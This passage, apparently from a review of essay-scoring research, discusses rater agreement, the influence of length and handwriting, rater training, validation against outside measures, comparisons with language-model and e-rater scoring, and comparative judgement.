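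Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis to identify groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found five "schools of thought", which Haswell and Elliot describe as emphasising ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, but the rest included a substantial core of agreement on general merit. Haswell and Elliot consider this core the study's key finding, since a single general factor lay behind the correlations among the schools. Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), which used 20 readers and 38 essays, had similarly found a large general factor, along with three weak groups that might have arisen by chance.

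A general factor is evidence that readers respond to something in common, but that could be writing quality, shared error or both.

Readers in every field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Perhaps readers in all the fields had roughly the same standard and the English teachers applied it more consistently. Two inconsistent lawyers would then agree less with each other than either would with a consistent teacher. This is some evidence against the idea that English teachers have a private standard that other educated readers don't recognise, but it doesn't rule out a preference shared by readers in all six fields.

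### Essay length

Researchers have studied length more than any other influence on raters. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, counted the words in 2,820 essays from the first sittings of the 2005 version of the SAT, an American college entrance test that gave students 25 minutes to write. Word count correlated with essay score at 0.62, so length accounted for 39% of the variance in scores. This was less than critics had claimed. Perelman had looked at a small set of essays used to train raters and told a reporter that grading by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time.

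Kobrin and colleagues reply that developing a point of view takes a certain length, and that raters are supposed to reward development. They also note that one 220-word essay scored 11 out of 12, although the average length was 290 words.

If their reply is right, much of the correlation with length isn't error. Students who have more to say write more, so length would correlate with scores even if no rater noticed it. In the model above, length contributes to $S_i$ only where raters give an essay more credit for its length than its quality deserves, so even a high correlation between length and scores doesn't measure shared error.

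Whether longer writing is better also depends on the task. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) note in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* that a five-paragraph argument needs a certain length, whereas a good email is usually short. They also cite the view that how much someone can write in a foreign language is itself a sign of ability.

Perelman argues that the link between essay length and score comes mainly from short tests on unfamiliar topics. In the data he collected, length explained 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. These figures come from different tests and students, so time may not be the only cause. Assignments that allow more time also tend to specify a length, so the essays vary less in length. Length then explains less of the variance in scores, even if raters value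 it just as much.

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and ability on essay scores, using 2,389 essays that pupils in Germany and Switzerland had written for a task from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Length correlated at only 0.36 with the pupils' English proficiency, which the researchers estimated from grades, reading and listening tests, and the pupils' own view of their writing. Proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in essay scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. The increase may reflect a bias towards long essays, but it may also reflect writing skills that the proficiency measures missed, because none of them tested writing directly.

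The researchers then ran an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers rated essays of different lengths. Within each group of essays in this table, the professional raters had all given the same score:

| Professional score | Trainees' average, short essays | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave lower scores to longer essays, especially weak ones. This could mean that the trainees were biased against length or that the professionals were biased in favour of it. If a long essay got a 2 from the professionals partly because of its length, it must be worse in other ways than a short essay that got a 2. A trainee who ignored length would then correctly prefer the short one. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it implausible that beginners would be less biased than experts.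 The experiment can't show which group was biased, because it held the professional score constant and not the quality of the writing.

### Length and language models

In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos reported that language models' scores follow essay length much less closely than human scores do. On 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, the correlation between length and score was 0.73 for the human raters and a median of 0.42 for the 18 downloadable models. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays half a point higher than the raters did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give less weight to length may be closer to what the rubric describes.

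Much of this gap could simply come from less accurate scoring, because random error lowers a score's correlation with everything, including length. The median model correlated at 0.53 with the human scores, and two raters agree at 0.745 on this dataset. A model that valued length exactly as the raters do, but made more random errors, would therefore have a correlation with length of about

$$\frac{0.73 \times 0.53}{0.745} = 0.52.$$

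If each reference score is the mean of two ratings, the expected figure is about 0.45. The observed 0.42 is lower than both, so the models may well give length less weight than raters do. But the difference is probably much smaller than the gap between 0.73 and 0.42.

Rangel and Davalos also tested a scorer that used only essay length. They set its score boundaries with 100 human-scored essays, and it had a QWK of 0.688 on the rest, higher than any of the 18 models reached from the rubric alone. Combining length with the average score of the three best models gave a QWK of 0.758, slightly above the agreement between two raters. With the same calibration but without length, those three models reached only 0.621.

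Some of that improvement may come from better measurement of how fully students developed their ideas, and some may be shared error, as in the example of the machine with added features. Rangel and Davalos warn that adding length partly copies the raters' behaviour, and they advise against it for important decisions. They still recommend that evaluators report how well length alone would do. If a machine has a QWK of 0.70 on these essays, little of its agreement requires reading the text, because length alone reaches 0.688.

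### Spelling, handwriting and first impressions

Like length, language errors and handwriting can affect scores more than they should. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study in which errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling affected trainee teachers' judgements even though the teachers were told to grade only content. In another, good essays with more language errors got lower marks even on criteria that concerned only content. They also cite evidence that handwriting affects teachers' grades.

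SAT essays that reached a second page averaged 7.4 out of 12, compared with 5.3 for those that didn't. Word count accounted for most of the difference, but a gap of 0.7 points remained after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for it. Raters may have been responding to the look of a full page, but the study was not an experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes a related problem, *illusory halo*, in which a rater's general impression of an essay affects the scores for separate criteria. An essay with many spelling mistakes might then get low scores for both content and conventions. If two raters do this, they will agree about the content, and a programme could mistake their agreement for evidence that they judged it well.

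Reading quickly may make such effects stronger. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes the criticism that raters in large programmes read hastily and let their first impression determine the score. An opening paragraph can sway every rater in the same direction.

### How training can narrow what raters notice

Training may reduce individual error, but it can also raise agreement by getting raters to ignore part of what makes writing good. Suppose the quality of an essay has two independent parts, its argument and its organisation, each with a variance of 0.25. Untrained raters respond to both, with an individual error variance of 0.5. Training could cut that error variance to 0.05 in two ways:

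| | Before training | After training, judging both parts | After training, judging organisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of one rating with quality | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of an unlimited panel's mean with quality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In both cases, agreement between raters would rise substantially. In the second, however, each rating has become a worse measure of quality, and adding raters cannot make up for the part of quality that the ratings miss.

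Haswell and Elliot describe scoring traditions that differ in how much they restrict raters. In *pooled-rater scoring*, raters get little or no training and the programme simply combines their scores. *Adjusted-rater scoring* uses guides, anchor essays and training, and resolves large disagreements. In *trait-informed scoring*, raters consider only a few selected traits. Stephen Wiseman, who ran a pooled-rater examination in Devon in the 1940s, objected to marking separate qualities because the essay that was obviously best often didn't receive the highest mark.

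Perelman similarly argues that, after the Second World War, American testing programmes made raters more consistent through changes that also produced a kind of writing that hardly exists outside tests. The programmes gave every student the same question, scored with a rubric and severely limited the time.

The argument for training raters is that students' scores shouldn't depend on the tastes of whoever reads their work. Paul Diederich, who led the 1961 study, had argued in 1946 that two readers should "look for the same things" to protect students from "individual quirks of judgment". Critics later blamed the 1961 study for encouraging rubrics that oversimplify writing. In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell (2014) replies that the scale Diederich developed from the study was meant to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences.

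Training doesn't necessarily remove raters' preference for length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which scores correlated slightly more strongly with length among experienced raters than among novices. One suggestion is to train raters with essays of different lengths at every score level.

### Writing as an effect on readers

All of this assumes that there is such a thing as an essay's quality. In the critique of the ASAP study, Perelman argues that writing can't be marked like the answer to a maths problem, because it is an act by which one person informs, persuades or moves another. On this view, an essay is good if it has the effect its writer intended on the readers it was written for.

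Perelman's main complaint is that the study never defined the *construct* of writing, the ability the scores were meant to measure. The organisers also removed the paragraph breaks from the essays they gave to the machines, so the machine scores couldn't reflect how well students had divided up their arguments. For the question about docking airships, the scoring notes listed the obstacles a student could mention. Perelman thought a simple program that searched for key phrases and their synonyms could score those answers well without assessing writing.

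Measurement specialists usually reply that a test needs a construct that raters can apply consistently. An essay's effect depends on the reader, and students can't prepare for a test whose standard changes from one reader to the next. Eckes describes good ratings as containing very little error or bias and fully representing the construct as the rubric defines it. On this account, a rater who rewards something outside the rubric adds *construct-irrelevant variance*, even if other raters do the same.

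The two sides agree more than this suggests. Perelman also wants a stated construct, but a broader one that includes the writer's audience and purpose. Slomp notes that Perelman and Norbert Elliot listed better models of constructs as an aim shared by writing scholars and measurement specialists.

People still disagree about whether a rubric can cover enough of what writing does. Raters may fail to follow the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. If quality means whatever the rubric rewards, only the first is an error. But if a rubric for persuasive letters has no criterion for persuasiveness, raters can follow it perfectly and still give high scores to letters that wouldn't persuade anyone.

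Testing an essay's effect directly would require suitable readers, and a rater working through a stack of essays on the same question is an unusual reader. The 53 readers in the 1961 study were closer to a real audience for educated prose. They agreed only weakly, which shows how much an essay's effect can vary between readers, but their judgments had enough in common to suggest that the effect isn't purely personal.

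### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Raters can disagree for several reasons, which call for different responses. A tired rater may overlook a paragraph. Two careful raters may interpret a rule differently, like those who disagreed over whether a passing mention counts as using a source. Raters who agree on every rule may still value different qualities. One teacher may prefer an original but untidy argument to a conventional, well-organized one, while another prefers the reverse. If a holistic rubric doesn't say how to weigh originality against organization, neither teacher is making a mistake.

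Having raters score the same essays again can separate the first cause from the others, because a slip is unlikely to recur. Haswell and Elliot report that Douglas Finlayson, in a 1951 study of essays by Edinburgh schoolchildren, put the reliability of one marker's repeated marks at about 0.69. If two such markers correlated at 0.50, about 31% of the variance in their marks would come from inconsistency within each marker and 19% from lasting differences between them. The programme could then clarify the rubric and have the markers score new essays. Any lasting differences that this removes were probably due to ambiguity, and those that remain are more likely to reflect values.

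Raters' reasons can help too, because the same score may rest on different judgements. In *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, Thompson points out that English teachers agree well when they quickly sort papers by general impression, but that we don't know which qualities decide the sorting. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared one rater's written reasons with those of seven language models on 30 emails by learners of Chinese. The models' reasons were generally no more similar to the rater's when the scores matched than when they differed by a point. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were a point apart. The sample is small and the measure may partly reflect wording, but the result suggests that equal scores shouldn't be treated as evidence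 of the same reasoning.

In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers raters would disagree about. They had GPT-4 write six explanations of the score for each of 2,750 short answers and measured how much the explanations varied in meaning. The correlation between this variation and the difference between the two human scores was only 0.17. It was about 0.2 in biology and English and almost zero in science. The researchers suggest using the variation to flag answers for a teacher to check, but it would miss many disputed answers. It also doesn't show whether the raters disagreed because of a slip, an unclear rule or a difference in values.

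### When to keep all the ratings

A single reference score is easiest to defend when the programme has stated what it is measuring, its raters come from the group whose judgement the score is meant to reflect, and most of their disagreement comes from carelessness. Averaging their scores then mainly removes mistakes.

If the rubric is ambiguous, the programme should settle the rule and rescore the affected essays before averaging the scores. For example, if one rater gives an essay a 5 and another gives it a 3 because they interpret the cap on essays with too few sources differently, the average of 4 is wrong under either interpretation.

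A programme may need one score to decide who passes, even when its raters have different values. That score reflects a choice about whose values count and how much, and a different mix of raters would change it. Researchers who build a dataset can leave that choice to its users by publishing every rating as well as any combined score.

Keeping the individual ratings also allows a fuller test of machines. Suppose ten raters give one essay five 2s and five 5s, and another essay five 3s and five 4s. Both average 3.5, but the raters disagree much more about the first. An evaluator could have a machine estimate the probability of each score and compare these probabilities with the raters' actual split. A machine that gave both essays an even chance of a 3 or a 4 would match the split on the second essay but not the first, although its average prediction would equal the raters' average for both.

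Estimating the full distribution of ratings for an essay takes many raters. With ten raters, an observed share of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and even with 53 raters the margin is about 13 points. Most programmes could afford this many ratings only for a small sample of essays, and two ratings aren't enough to tell real disagreement from one rater's mistake. Even a full distribution doesn't correct errors that raters share.

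## Testing reference scores against evidence beyond the ratings

Asking more raters to apply the same rubric to the same essays won't reveal an error they all share. To find such an error, an evaluator needs information beyond those ratings, such as the student's other writing or grades in later courses.

### Other writing by the same student

Two raters can agree perfectly about an essay even if its writer couldn't do as well on another topic. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, measured how consistent scores were both between raters and between writing tasks. They had 67 Dutch pupils, aged 11 and 12, write on three topics in each of four genres: persuasive letters, argumentative essays, adventure stories and personal stories. Three student teachers rated most of the texts by comparing them with an average text scored at 100.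 The researchers retyped the texts before rating so that handwriting could not affect the scores.

Only 10% of the variance in scores came from general differences between pupils. Another 19% arose because pupils did better on some topics than on others within a genre, and 36% was random error or raters' disagreement about particular pupils. From the published variances, we can calculate the expected correlation between two ratings of a pupil's work, assuming that the same raters score every pupil:

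| What the two raters read | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same text | 0.48 |
| Two texts in the same genre on different topics | 0.20 |
| Two texts in different genres | 0.14 |

Double scoring measures only the 0.48.

Suppose a programme can pay for 12 readings per pupil and wants to measure general writing skill. The reliability of the mean score is 0.28 if 12 raters read a single text, but 0.64 if one rater reads each of 12 texts spread across the four genres. Even an unlimited number of raters reading one text would raise it to only 0.30. Lee and Kantor, in *Dependability of New ESL Writing Test Scores*, also found that adding tasks was more efficient than adding ratings per essay. Hill's finding that three essays gave steadier pass-fail decisions than one is consistent with these results.

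The score on a single text can still be accurate. A pupil may write a convincing letter and a dull adventure story, and accurate scores should reflect the difference. Bouwer and colleagues note that some researchers consider such task-specific skill part of writing ability. The low correlations are a reason not to treat one essay's score as a measure of the pupil. They also depend on the genre. Differences between pupils accounted for 24% of the variance in personal stories but only 12–15% in the other genres.

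Consistency across tasks is more useful for comparing two ways of scoring the same texts. The students' own unevenness is then the same for both, so any difference must come from the scoring or from chance. Song and colleagues, whose human results for email replies appeared earlier, also had seven language models score the Chinese learners' texts:

| | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
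|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, same task | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Two raters, different tasks of the same type | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Dividing the bottom figure by the top one removes the effect of disagreement between raters. For emails, the result is 0.63 for the human raters and 0.44 for the models, so the models' ranking of the students changed more from one email to the next. For stories, the results were about equal, at 0.75 for the human raters and 0.73 for the models. With only 30 students, the difference for emails may be due to chance. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

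Weigle found that e-rater was more consistent across essay questions than individual human raters on TOEFL essays. Greater consistency isn't always better, because a machine can achieve it by measuring habits that a student brings to every essay, such as using long words, while ignoring how well the student answered the question.

*Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* (Haberman, 2011) considers training the machine to predict the expected human score over both of a student's essays. This method has the same problem, because it would favour features that reflect lasting skill but also any lasting writing habit that raters overvalue.

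### Grades, coursework and teachers' judgements

If essay scores measure writing ability, they should be related to how well students write outside the test. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, examined this with about 900 prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges. The students wrote two essays for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, supplied two pieces of coursework, and reported their grades and their views of their own writing.

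Two people and e-rater scored every essay. For each essay, the researchers trained e-rater on the other essays that answered the same question, so it never learned from the score it had to predict. Each correlation below is based on 721 to 890 students:

| Outside measure | One human reader | Two human readers | E-rater | One human reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
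| The same coursework, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Student's comparison of own writing with peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Overall grades | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Accomplishments, such as publishing an article | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

E-rater predicted grades in writing courses almost as well as one human reader did, but it was clearly worse at predicting the grades that trained readers gave to coursework. It predicted overall grades and accomplishments almost as well as two readers did, though neither e-rater nor the readers predicted these well. Replacing the second reader with e-rater made predictions only slightly worse on most measures.

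Powers and colleagues suggest several reasons for e-rater's weaker results, including the small number of training essays for each question and the fact that its scores varied less than the readers' did. The smaller variation can't explain much by itself, because a correlation doesn't change when every score moves closer to the average by the same proportion.

All the correlations are modest, partly because the outside measures also contain error. The trained readers' average grade for two pieces of coursework had a reliability of 0.57. Dividing the correlations with that grade by the square root of its reliability, 0.75, estimates what they would be if the grade contained no error. The estimates are 0.50 for two human readers and 0.32 for e-rater.

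In the table, the two human readers' GRE scores correlated at 0.38 with trained readers' grades for coursework, but at only 0.16 with professors' grades for the same work. Professors may have rewarded knowledge of the subject, and an A may mean different things in different courses. The trained readers may also have shared the GRE readers' preferences, in which case the 0.38 partly reflects shared error. We can't determine from these correlations which explanation is right.

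In some studies, machine scores agreed with outside measures as well as human scores did, or better. Later research by Weigle on TOEFL essays found that e-rater and human scores both correlated moderately with outside measures of writing ability, including students' and instructors' assessments, with few differences between the two. Powers and colleagues also describe a 1997 study in which machine scores correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test of how well the writers understood their topic, compared with 0.70 for human scores. That machine compared the meanings of words and passages, so it may have been better at detecting knowledge of the topic, which is different from writing well.

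Even a high correlation with grades or coursework wouldn't prove that a score measures writing quality, because those measures also rely on human judgment. Klobucar, Deane and colleagues give an example from the New Jersey Institute of Technology in *Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*. Teachers there base course grades on their evaluations of student writing, and human scorers use rubrics to rate portfolios of students' papers.

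Suppose writing quality accounts for 30% of the variance in course grades. Another 20% comes from a liking for formal vocabulary that teachers share with the test's raters, and the rest comes from other things. If quality and formal vocabulary are unrelated, three possible test scores would compare as follows:

| What the test score measures | Correlation with course grades | Correlation with quality |
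|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Formal vocabulary alone | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both in equal parts | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The mixed score is the best predictor of grades, although it is a worse measure of quality than the first.

An outside measure is most useful when it doesn't share the error the evaluator suspects. For example, if raters favour neat handwriting in an exam, their scores should predict the quality of typed coursework less well than scores for typed copies of the same exam essays. Some newer research compares test writing with coursework more closely. *Across Performance Contexts* (McCaffrey, Zhang and Burstein, 2022) compares the language of test essays and course assignments by 180 university students, and relates that language to the students' academic results. *Design and Evaluation of Automated Writing Evaluation Models* (Bridgeman and Ramineni, 2017) examines how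 automated scoring relates to writing in naturalistic settings. Such work could help identify features that earn credit in a timed essay but have little to do with success elsewhere.

### Turning comparisons into scores

*Comparative judgement* uses the same evidence as rating but gives judges a different task. They see two essays at a time and decide which is better, without scoring either. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a score for each essay. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare things more consistently than they judge them one at a time. For example, most people can tell which of two objects is heavier even if they can't estimate the weight of either.

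The usual model is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If essays A and B have scores $v_A$ and $v_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{v_A - v_B}}{1 + e^{v_A - v_B}}.$$

In Jones and Davies's example, A has a score of 1.65 and B has −0.72. The difference is 2.37, and $e^{2.37}$ is about 10.7, so the probability that A wins is 10.7/11.7, or 0.91.

In practice, we know the judges' decisions and have to estimate the scores from them. Suppose judges compare essays A and B four times and prefer A three times. The best-fitting probability that A wins is then 3/4. This requires $e^{v_A - v_B} = 3$, so A's score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than B's. If B also beats essay C three times out of four, then B is 1.10 above C and A is 2.20 above C. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

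Because of these indirect links, judges don't have to compare every pair. There are 11,175 possible pairs of 150 essays, but a common guideline is to collect ten decisions per essay, or 1,500 in all. Software then finds the scores that make the judges' decisions most probable.

Comparing essays removes differences in severity, because a judge has to prefer one essay however harsh they are. If judge $j$ lowers every essay by $\alpha_j$, the difference between two essays stays the same:

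$$(v_A - \alpha_j) - (v_B - \alpha_j) = v_A - v_B.$$

A judge also can't avoid extreme scores, since there aren't any to give. But a preference that all the judges share does not cancel out. With $Q$ for quality and $S$ for shared error, as before, the model estimates

$$(Q_A + S_A) - (Q_B + S_B).$$

Suppose essays A and B are equally good, but A's neat handwriting is worth an extra 0.5 logits to every judge. A will then win 62% of the time, and collecting more decisions will make the estimate of its undeserved lead more precise without removing it. Preferences that differ between judges distort the results less, because they partly cancel when several judges see each essay. Jones and Davies recommend using several judges because experts value different things in an essay.

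The method also provides no pass mark, because the scores only place essays relative to one another. To report results against a fixed standard, a programme has to include some essays whose standard is already known, as it does with the many-facet Rasch model.

### A comparison of marking methods

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tests comparative judgement against other ways of marking. Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs exam boards, published the study. Walland and Benton divided 450 handwritten essays from the June 2019 GCSE English language exam into three sets of 150 with the same distribution of original marks, and tried a different method on each set.

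In *pairwise comparative judgement*, judges chose the better of two essays. In *rank ordering*, they put packs of ten essays in order. The third method, *levels-only marking*, simplified the exam's usual mark scheme. Markers chose one level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, but didn't give an exact mark within each level. Fifteen experienced GCSE markers took part, ten of whom did levels-only marking.

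As an outside check, the researchers correlated the results with the students' marks for a similar essay in another paper of the same exam. They also estimated how long each method would take for 1,000 essays. "Readings" in this table means comparisons for the pairwise method and packs for rank ordering:

| Method | Readings per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
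|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

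Three markers who assigned only levels together took about as long as one marker using the original scheme, and their average predicted the other essay significantly better. On those essays, the original marks had a correlation of 0.63. Pairwise judgement also predicted the other essay significantly better than the original marking did, but only with the full set of decisions, which took almost four times as long. These times exclude training and monitoring.

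The improvement in levels-only marking seems to come from averaging. A single levels-only mark predicted the other essay about as well as the original mark did. If averaging removes only random rater error, the correlation for three markers should be

$$0.62 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.84}{0.63}} = 0.72,$$

which is very close to the observed 0.71. There is therefore no sign that the simpler scheme captured something about the writing that the original scheme missed.

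Walland and Benton warn that reliability figures aren't strictly comparable between the methods because they produce different kinds of scale. With four comparisons per essay, pairwise judgement had a reliability of 0.38, but it predicted the other essay about as well as one levels-only mark with a reliability of 0.63. Rank ordering had the highest reliability and the weakest prediction, though the original marks for its set of essays also predicted the other essay least well. The differences in prediction between the three new methods were not significant, and using different essays for each method made differences harder to detect.

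The other essay was also handwritten, so comparing scores on the two essays can't rule out a bias towards neat handwriting. If markers favour it, students with neat handwriting gain on both essays, which raises the correlation. The researchers mention the concern that judges in pairwise comparisons may respond to handwriting. In follow-up work, they found that scoring the other essay by pairwise judgement as well made no difference to the correlation, but both sets of judges would still have seen the handwriting.

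A programme could test for this bias by giving one group of judges the handwritten essays and another group typed copies, with spelling mistakes and corrections left in, as Bouwer and colleagues did when they retyped their pupils' work. If the first group ranks neatly written essays higher than the second group does, the difference estimates the effect of handwriting. A similar experiment with spelling could show whether mistakes affect scores meant to reflect content alone. Length is much harder to test this way, because adding or cutting words usually changes the content too.
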